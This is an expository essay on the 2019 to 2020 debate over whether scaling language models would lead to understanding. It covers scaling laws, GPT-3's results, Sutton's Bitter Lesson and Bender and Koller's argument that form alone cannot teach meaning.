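# Academic skepticism about scaling language models, 2019 to 2020

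## Language models and the idea of scale, 2018 to 2020

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict missing or next words in text. Researchers usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Between February 2018 and May 2020, the best-known language models grew almost two-thousandfold, from about 93 million parameters to 175 billion. In the same period, many researchers argued that this growth would not lead to machines that understand language. Most of them worked in academic natural language processing (academic NLP), the university-centered community that publishes at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Well-known skeptics outside that community included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook.

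Skeptics opposed the scaling hypothesis, the view that enlarging existing kinds of model is enough to produce new and eventually general abilities. "Scale" here means parameters, training data and computation together. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, presents a strong version, in which intelligence is simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. One can believe much less than that and still expect bigger models to be more useful, and much of the confusion in the dispute comes from the difference between these two views.

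### Predicting the next word

OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model of the period, learned by predicting the next word in a text, billions of times over. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes an unfinished sentence that illustrates the task: "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a".

It does so by giving a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, a list of words and word fragments called tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, as that of GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2 did, and that the model is new and has no preferences. Then "bat" gets a probability of about 0.00002. The training program looks up the real next word and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. Here the loss is −ln(0.00002), or about 10.8. The program then shifts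 every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and moves on. If the model later gives "bat" a probability of one half, the loss on this word falls to about 0.7. For a whole passage the probabilities multiply:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Nobody has to label the training text, because the token that comes next in the text is the correct answer. The first, general round of training on a large body of text is called pretraining. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

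In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) offered a reason why predicting the next word might teach a model more than which words tend to follow which. Ordinary web pages contain tasks that people carry out in passing. In one of their examples, a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" says that it sounds better in French, and the next word is "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" has done a small piece of translation. Their "speculation" was that a large enough model would learn many such tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

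### Separate tasks and shared tests

Academic NLP had instead divided language into tasks, and a research group would typically design a system for one task and train it on examples that people had labeled by hand. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, worked on six standard tasks: answering questions about a passage, textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), working out who did what to whom, finding which phrases refer to the same thing, spotting names, and grading the sentiment of movie reviews. The labeled collections could be large, with about 550,000 sentence pairs in the one for entailment.

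Linguistic theory shaped how tasks were defined, through categories such as predicates and their arguments, and sometimes how systems were designed. For example, some researchers trained the lower layers of a network to recognize parts of speech so that the upper layers would parse sentences better. Neural networks had displaced much of this kind of engineering by 2017, and some people were unhappy about it.

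Researchers across the field compared models on shared benchmarks, which are standard test sets used for scoring. The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, appeared in 2018 and averaged nine tasks into one score on a public leaderboard. The tasks included judging whether a sentence was grammatical, whether two questions were paraphrases, and whether one statement implied another. The largest training set held about 392,000 examples, while several others held fewer than 10,000. Models improved so quickly that a harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), SuperGLUE's designers wanted tasks "beyond the scope of current state-of-the-art systems" that most college-educated English speakers could still solve. One of its eight tasks was to decide whether a word had the same sense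 in two sentences.

Both names contain or imply the word "understanding". The leaderboards measured the share of right answers, and whether right answers are good evidence of understanding became a large part of the argument. Sam Bowman, who checked leaderboard submissions while teaching at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that more and more of them were old or simple ideas scaled up.

### From ELMo to Turing-NLG

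ELMo, the model that Peters and colleagues introduced, still fitted the older practice of building a separate system for each task. They pretrained it on about 30 million sentences, froze its parameters, and fed its output into the existing systems for six tasks, improving all six systems.

ELMo was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence in order and carries a running summary from word to word. Such networks are slow to train, and extra hardware can't easily fix this. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the summary at each word depends on the summary at the word before, so the computer must work through them in sequence however many processors it has. The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, drops the running summary. At each layer it compares every position in the text with every other, an operation called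 attention. It also adds a signal to each word to mark its position. During training a computer can process all the positions at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text.

Google, where most of the team worked, benefited immediately. The larger of the team's two models set a new single-model record for English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with roughly a sixth of the computation that went into the company's earlier system. Linguists were less enthusiastic. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled to Quanta Magazine that one of the inventors, presenting the model to academics, stressed "how aggressively this model was not designed with any insights from language".

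BERT, a transformer that Google released in October 2018, changed daily practice in academic NLP. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15 percent of the tokens in a text and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides, whereas GPT models use only the words to the left. They then fine-tuned the model for each task by adding one small output layer and continuing to train all the parameters on labeled examples. Researchers no longer needed to design a custom model for each task, and fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialized chips. The larger version, BERT-large, scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT.

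The same paper contains an early and rather clean experiment on model size. Devlin and colleagues trained versions of BERT with 3 to 24 layers by otherwise the same procedure. Accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.6 percent on GLUE's largest entailment task, and from 79.8 to 87.8 percent on a paraphrase task with only 3,600 labeled examples. The second result was surprising because a big model might have done badly with so little task data. They used the phrase "extreme model sizes" to refer to 340 million parameters.

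| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | How it was applied to a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | February 2018 | 93 million | Output fed into a separate system for each task |
| BERT-large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | Fine-tuning |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Prompt only |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | Fine-tuning |
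| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Mostly fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Prompt only, usually with examples |

OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-2 for particular tasks. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the model as trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and announces that the company would hold back the full version for fear of misuse. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. The results were mixed at best. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems in answering questions about a passage, without the 127,000 training examples those systems had used. But its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences drawn at random from the article, and it answered only 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly.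 Radford and colleagues judged its performance without task training to be far from usable in practice. They also reported that results improved steadily across four model sizes, which could be read as a reason to expect further gains or as a sign of how much improvement was still needed.

T5 returned to fine-tuning and raised the best SuperGLUE score from 84.6 to 88.9 within months of the benchmark's release. Microsoft said it built Turing-NLG because of "the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results." By then size had become an engineering problem. A model above 1.3 billion parameters did not fit on a single GPU, so engineers had to split it across several and synchronize the parts. Mohit Iyyer, a co-author of the ELMo paper, called this sequence of models the "scaling wars" in *GPT-3 and the future of language modeling* (2020), a lecture to graduate students at the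 University of Massachusetts Amherst.

### What GPT-3 did differently

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture apart from a change in the attention pattern. They made the model more than a hundred times larger and trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages with some books and Wikipedia. They also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, which let them test earlier scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's error from its scale). The results followed the predicted trend with small deviations.

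The researchers used the model in a new way, through few-shot prompting, in which the user places a few worked examples in the model's input and leaves the last one unfinished. Iyyer's lecture gives the translation prompt "Translate English to French: sea otter => loutre de mer, cheese =>". The model continues the text, ideally with "fromage". Its parameters do not change, and nothing carries over to the next user. Between 10 and 100 examples usually fit into GPT-3's input. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, said in a press statement that the team had set out to build a model ten times larger than any before it and that few-shot learning "emerged" from it as a new capability.

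With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, the field's main test. A BERT-large model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system held the record at 89.0. GPT-3 did set a record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it reached 86.4 percent against the previous best of 68.0. Whether the examples helped or hurt also depended on model size. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percent and raised GPT-3's by 10. But on the SuperGLUE task about word senses, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing.

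These scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-3's training text included material from the benchmarks. Brown and colleagues had tried to filter it out, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. They rescored the model on only the questions that showed no overlap and found little change on most tests. They marked the results on two benchmarks as doubtful.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists many limitations of GPT-3. In longer texts, the model repeated itself, lost coherence and contradicted itself. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a refrigerator. It was trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. It was expensive to run, its decisions were hard to interpret, and it retained the biases of its training data. The paper leaves open whether few-shot prompting taught the model a new task or only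 helped it recognize one from pretraining, and suggests that the answer may vary from task to task.

They also raised a more basic worry about training models to predict the next word, which treats every token as equally important. This training produces a predictor, while a useful assistant might need to pursue goals. It also gives the model no contact with video or the physical world, so the model lacks grounding, the connection of words to things outside language. For these reasons, they wrote that scaling pure prediction "is likely to hit limits" and that another method would probably have to supplement it. They suggested learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images.

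### Three questions

People on both sides of the dispute often ran together three questions that can have different answers.

- **Understanding:** does a language model grasp what words mean, or only how they pattern? The answer depends heavily on what one takes meaning to be, and a test score cannot settle it alone.
- **Capability:** does more scale let models do more things, and do them better? This is a matter of measurement, provided that the tests measure what they are supposed to.
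- **Sufficiency:** is scale alone enough, without new designs, other kinds of data or other kinds of training? Here one has to add "enough for what?", and the disputants often didn't.

A researcher can answer no to one of these questions and yes to another. Ray Mooney, who directs the artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quanta Magazine that he still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model of how to process language. But he had not foreseen that it "could do amazing things" given a lot of data.

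The skeptics made different arguments. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a claim about understanding that would hold even if scores kept rising. Other linguists examined BERT's scores and doubted that the model was as capable as they suggested. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, whom the GPT-3 paper quotes, directly questioned the returns to size. They noted that doubling a model's size had recently raised the score on LAMBADA by 1.5 percentage points, and concluded that further enlargement by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Marcus and LeCun both denied that scaling was sufficient but disagreed about what else was needed. Marcus wanted more knowledge and structure built in from the start, while LeCun wanted machines to learn nearly everything, though from much more than text.

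Brown and colleagues had produced the best evidence yet that scale increases capability, but on whether scale is sufficient, their paper is closer to LeCun's view than to Branwen's essay.

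## The case that scale would be enough

*The Scaling Hypothesis* separates a strong version of the idea from a weak one. In the strong version, scale is sufficient once researchers have a network design that can grow, such as the transformer. They need only train ever larger copies on varied enough data, and more sophisticated behavior will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on that data. In the weak version, which Branwen attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, general intelligence still requires a series of inventions, roughly one for each module of a mammalian brain, though each module will improve with scale once somebody has invented it. The case for the strong version drew on the history of AI, measurements of prediction error, and an argument about what it takes to predict text well.

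### Sutton's bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 13, 2019) described a pattern he thought had recurred over seventy years. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a rival method with less built-in knowledge and far more computation overtakes theirs. Sutton attributed this to researchers planning as if the supply of computation were fixed, even though computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If the supply were fixed, human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program.

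Sutton's leading example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about the game. Go programs had similar success twenty years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-coded knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering structure, and that search and learning were the two that seemed to scale without limit. He thought they should stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", a list that closely matches what Marcus wanted to build in.

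Replies appeared within days. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks can recognize an object anywhere in a picture because people designed them to, and people also choose the architecture and label the training images. Brooks also thought the demand for computing and power was unsustainable, because chips were improving more slowly and a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Shimon Whiteson of Oxford, quoted in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, saw the same history as a success for human knowledge. He argued that researchers had tried many ideas and thrown out the 99 percent that failed, and that the remaining 1 percent mattered as much as the computation did.

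Sutton could accept a good deal of this. His essay already grants that modern vision systems keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", so part of the disagreement is over how much structure to build in. The essay does not address how the supply of data affects the need for built-in assumptions. According to Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam argued in a reply that a learner with plenty of data needs few of them, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data is scarce. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Michael Nielsen quotes in his reflections on the essay, gave the example of lattice field theory, where some problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become tractable when researchers build in the known symmetries. Welling's argument made language a promising case for Sutton, because the web offered so much text.

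Katherine Bailey's reply was more about understanding than capability. Researchers had once treated chess as a measure of intelligence because they believed a program would have to think as people do to win, but programs won without doing so. Dynamically Typed reports that Bailey suspected any metric precise enough to be usable can be met without anything people would recognize as intelligence. If so, better scores on language benchmarks would confirm Sutton's lesson without showing whether the models understood anything.

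It isn't clear that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. People have to write the text that a language model learns from, whereas a chess program can generate unlimited data by playing itself. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay on the ICLR Blogposts site, argues that scaling has therefore deepened the field's dependence on human knowledge. It quotes a 2025 interview in which Sutton was unsure whether language models fit the lesson. He said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that systems that learn from experience might overtake them.

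### Measuring what scale buys

No one can predict from Sutton's history how much the next increase in scale will improve a system. A team at the Chinese company Baidu had begun to measure this two years earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) took leading systems for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. The experiments used roughly fifty years of processor time.

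In all four areas the error followed a power law:

error ∝ (amount of data)^β

where β is a negative number. Under such a law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. For language models that predict whole words, β was about −0.066, so a doubling cut the loss by 4.4 percent. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. Translation was somewhat better at −0.128, and speech recognition much better at about −0.3. Existing theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, and the team could not explain the difference.

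Hestness and colleagues also found that two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent on word prediction, and that in general a better architecture lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. This looks like strong support for Sutton, since a better design gave a one-time gain while more data kept reducing the loss. The one-time gain can still be worth a lot because the curve is so shallow. With an exponent of −0.066, a design that lowers the loss by 5 percent helps about as much as doubling the training data.

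In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, extended the measurements to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, provided that neither of the other two was limiting performance. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a wide model with 6 layers was within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 layers, as in GPT-2. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel, although the models had trained only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

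"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It found that larger models learned more from each token, so a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about five times larger, use only about twice the data, and stop training well before the model has learned all it can.

Architecture still mattered, however. Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where more of the preceding text is relevant. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, a blog post from July 2020, uses the same contrast against Sutton, arguing that most advances came from inventing structures that could use more computation. Branwen thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at much greater expense. At the sizes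 that Kaplan's team tested, the evidence favors the blog post's argument.

### Working the GPT-3 formula

Branwen quotes the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted to their models:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a full day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The loss is the negative logarithm described earlier, averaged over all tokens. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2.

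Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, which gives a loss of 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, or about 1.73. A model with this loss assigns the actual next token a (geometric) average probability of e^−1.73, or about 18 percent.

| Computation | Petaflop/s-days | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Average probability of the real next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 times more | 36,400 | 1.55 | 21% |
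| 100 times more | 364,000 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 1,000 times more | 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 29% |

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.895, a cut of roughly 10 percent. The formula describes a very reliable improvement, but halving the loss would take almost two million times the computation.

Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have compared figures in different units. He got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 (perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain), which gives a loss in bits. The 1.73 is almost certainly in nats. A perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.30 nats, and the January formula of Kaplan and colleagues also gives 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their formula for predicting loss from training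 computation gives 1.76 for GPT-3, close to Branwen's 1.73. In nats, then, the loss fell by about 25 percent. This figure is rough, because the GPT-2 number is for web pages and the GPT-3 number appears to come from a different test text.

The correction does not weaken Branwen's argument and may strengthen it. He had asked what another 30 percent drop would bring if a 50 percent drop had brought so much. If the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was only about 25 percent, a thousandfold increase in computation could be expected to bring another drop at least as large.

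The formula might not hold that far. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws must eventually conflict. Their recipe adds data slowly as computation grows, so at some point the law for computation predicts a lower loss than the law for data permits. They estimated the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and they expected the trends to break there or earlier. They called this point many orders of magnitude away, but four months later GPT-3's training computation came within a factor of three of it. The last row of the table assumes 364 times as much computation as their estimate. Kaplan and colleagues also speculated that 1.7 nats might be close to the real unpredictability of text, in which case no model could reach 1.24.

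Any formula of this shape has to fail eventually, because its predicted loss approaches zero and text is never fully predictable. OpenAI later added a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that with this change, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less computation. That is strong evidence that loss is predictable. Kaplan's team had been more cautious in 2020, because they had no solid theory of why the laws held and so could not tell when to trust them.

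### From prediction to understanding

A lower loss matters mainly because of what a model must learn to reach it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in October 2019 that a model like GPT-2 would have achieved "the equivalent of understanding" if more data and computation ever let it predict perfectly. Marcus (2020) quotes the remark in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* and answers that prediction is only one component of comprehension. Even people can't predict text perfectly, since most sentences can continue in several ways, so Sutskever's claim is more plausible if "perfectly" means as well as anyone could.

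Branwen made the argument in more detail than Sutskever's remark, by following a model through its training. He measured the loss in bits per character and said that his numbers were illustrative, drawn from watching small networks learn. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. It first learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters, which brings the loss down to about 5. It then learns which strings of letters are words and how punctuation and plurals work, which brings the loss to between 3 and 4. At this stage, the words in its output are spelled correctly but don't make sense together.

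Next the model learns which words tend to appear together, such as nautical terms, or "Washington" and "Jefferson". This takes the loss below 3 bits. Word order then starts to matter, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington", and at around 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense.

The remaining errors are rare, and each one hardly affects the average loss. Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on that choice, or about 0.014 bits per character over the 73 characters of his full sentence, although no competent reader would make the mistake. Later errors are rarer still, such as a character who dies and is alive again ten sentences later, or ice cream that melts in a freezer. In another, a novelist describes a dozen people scheming against each other at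 dinner, and the model cannot keep track of what each of them wants.

Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, while good models of the kind he had watched scored somewhere above 1. A model at that level has little more to gain from learning spelling, grammar and topic, so he concluded that the remaining gap between it and a person must consist of facts, causes, intentions and reasoning. Training keeps lowering the loss, and from that point it can do so only if the model learns these. If a model ever predicted every kind of text as well as a person, including conversations and mathematics lessons, Branwen saw no grounds for denying that it understood.

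He also explained why a model might learn a general method instead of memorizing. Storing thousands of sums takes less of a network's capacity than representing a procedure for addition. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, and at some point the procedure takes less capacity than storing enough sums to predict them all. On this view, small models rely on superficial patterns because their size and data allow nothing better, and a bigger model with more varied data would fix this. Believers in scale could give this answer to anyone who caught a model using shortcuts.

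The argument gives good reason to think that text contains knowledge about the world. Some words are predictable only to a reader who knows that freezers are cold, and a model that learned this would predict them better. The argument is weaker on whether training will find such knowledge at a practical size. Its last step, from predicting like a person to understanding like one, assumes that behavior is enough to establish understanding, which many of the skeptics denied.

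### What a falling loss leaves open

Even a reliable scaling law does not predict which abilities a model will gain, or when. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens can be predicted without deep reasoning. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some kind of causal reasoning, and a model that learns it raises the probability of the right token from 10 to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2 nats, but the average falls by only about 0.0002. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training the same model again from a different random starting point changes the loss by about 0.02, a hundred times as much. So a model could gain an important ability without a visible change in the loss curve.

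Conversely, the loss can fall a long way while the model mostly memorizes names and dates. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 follow-up, Branwen noted that models memorize an enormous number of facts before they learn to reason, because facts help with prediction constantly and reasoning helps only occasionally. The formula cannot predict how much scale a model needs to get past memorizing facts.

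Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would mean better performance on language tasks, and suggested that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, where a steady aggregate figure does not show the particular technologies behind it. The comparison helps both sides, because it explains how few-shot prompting could appear without warning on a smooth curve, but also means that nobody could use the curve to promise that reasoning would come next. Branwen answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that these abilities would appear where they did, and he gave the same answer about what still larger models would learn.

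He tried to estimate the price of human-level prediction in a footnote that he called irresponsible extrapolation. If GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, which he inferred from patchy comparisons on a few tests, matching a person would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. That would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020, though he expected falling costs to reduce this to about $1 billion by 2038.

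Branwen's doubts about the theory were more basic. Before GPT-3, he wrote, the argument from prediction to intelligence had felt "too much like a magic trick". Computer science has many methods that would solve everything in principle but need computers larger than the universe, and next-word prediction might have been another. The necessary training signal might have required more text than exists. The architecture might have been incapable of abstraction at any size, or the models might have kept absorbing surface detail forever. Branwen had no theoretical reply to these possibilities. He changed his mind because GPT-3 worked, which surprised him too, since he had expected the returns to be flattening by about 100 billion parameters.

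## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

In July 2020, at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it is given. Branwen, by contrast, believed that a model able to predict text as well as a person would have to understand it. Bender and Koller's paper won the award for best work on the conference's theme, taking stock of the field. It also set off a long discussion, which the researcher Julian Michael analyzed that month, quoting from a conference chat that has since disappeared.

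The dispute had begun on Twitter. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) recalled that after Google released BERT she kept seeing claims that such models "understood" language, and that "interminable" online arguments led to the paper. BERT's developers made some of these claims themselves, writing of training "a model that understands sentence relationships". Bender and Koller called such phrases "gross overclaims" if they referred to human-like understanding, and said that writers who meant something more technical should define it.

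### Meaning as a relation

For Bender and Koller, form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. People produce it for a purpose, such as informing someone, getting something done or just being sociable, and this purpose is the communicative intent. They then define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M is the set of pairs (e, i) from E × I in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by recognizing that the speaker wants a particular window open. Intents can also concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds, as long as they are about something other than language.

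A second relation covers conventional meaning, the part that stays constant from one use to the next:

C ⊆ E × S

Here S is the set of standing meanings. A listener uses knowledge of English to get from the expression e to its standing meaning s, and knowledge of the situation and the speaker to get from s to the intent i. One of Bender and Koller's examples is "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera". The standing meaning of "Napoleon" is a French emperor, and the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces the same distinction to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, and calls its two sides linguistic meaning and speaker meaning.

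Bender and Koller claimed that a model trained only on expressions does not have enough information to learn either M or C. Including C makes the claim much stronger, since it might seem that a model could at least learn dictionary meanings from text. They did not choose among theories of standing meaning, but they required that standing meanings have an interpretation, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. This requirement rules out from the start any theory on which a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words.

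The requirement reflects an older problem, that of connecting symbols to things, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. He argued in 1990 that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle had imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following rules in books. Searle assumed that the answers would be perfect but denied that anything in the room understood them. Bender and Koller made the bolder prediction that a system that had learned only from form would eventually give bad answers.

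### The octopus, the code and the photographs

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

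Bender and Koller think the octopus could probably manage small talk. A and B have spent many evenings exchanging trivial notes about their day, and a reply to such a note is mainly social and only has to fit the text before it.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build and test one. It may have noticed that these words turn up in the same contexts as "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!" If it sends that reply, A may well be satisfied. But Bender and Koller say that A alone has given the reply its meaning, by assuming that whoever sends an English sentence means something by it.

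Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To give a useful answer, the octopus would have to connect words to real objects and do some reasoning and inventing. Bender and Koller expect it to fail here.

The message about the bear depends more on the physical world than the earlier small talk does, and it is also less like anything the octopus has read. The octopus could therefore fail because it lacks grounding or because it lacks relevant text. An octopus that had listened to a thousand survival instructors would be better prepared, and language models have been trained on a good deal of such material. Bender and Koller replied that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly form new intents and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies. Their reply assumes that a system without understanding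 can only memorize, which Branwen's argument about addition gives some reason to doubt.

Bender and Koller also offer two cleaner thought experiments. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They then ask the model to run a program, whose meaning they take to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the second, a model trains on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are "ridiculous". It would be unfair to expect a model to pass, because the training data lacks one side of the relation being tested.

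"Climbing towards NLU" also cites research on how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Infants in one experiment learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers whose caregivers name the thing they are already looking at have larger vocabularies. These findings are good evidence that children depend on other people's attention, but weaker evidence about text, because the children failed to learn from television even though it supplied pictures along with the words. Children also hear a tiny fraction of the language that goes into a large model, so the conclusion that "we should not expect machines" to learn from form alone doesn't follow directly.

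### A claim of principle and a claim of behavior

The paper makes two claims that need different kinds of evidence. One, a claim of principle, is that form carries too little signal for anyone to learn M or C from it. The argument is that meaning connects expressions to something outside language, the training data contains only expressions, and nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it. Bender told TIME that anyone who wants a system to learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic".

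The claim of behavior is that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect what it writes to the world. Bender and Koller inferred this from the claim of principle. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, pointed out that the claim is weak when taken literally, since it requires only that some test exist that the system would fail. Koller defended it in the conference chat, writing that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had seen only form. Bender wrote that whether the octopus could fool A mattered less than what was missing from its input.

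In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller conceded that large language models might become "important components" of a full solution. They thought BERT had probably learned "something about meaning", in the sense that syntax and word similarity reflect meaning without being meaning. They also said their argument did not apply to models trained further on tasks such as reading comprehension, where the answers provide information about how one piece of text relates to another. This exempts most of the systems that academic researchers were then building on BERT, as well as later chatbots, which developers train further on people's instructions and judgments.

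Bender and Koller compared the field to a climber who is gaining height quickly but may be on the wrong hill. Earlier generations of computational linguists had also felt they were making steady progress, until the limits of their methods became clear. Bender and Koller did not predict that larger models would be useless or that benchmark scores would stop rising. They advised researchers to design tests more carefully, check each model on several tasks, and study why it succeeded as closely as why it failed. A researcher could accept both the warning and the advice without accepting that text alone can't teach meaning.

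### Asking a model about the bear

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on their bear example in December 2019. Given a plain request for help, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt, in which a survivalist begins to give advice, and printed the first five continuations from a version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full model. In one, the survivalist recommends taking a stick, punching the bear and running to the store. In another, the advice is "#YouCanDoIt". They also had the model complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other contained no number. They wrote that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

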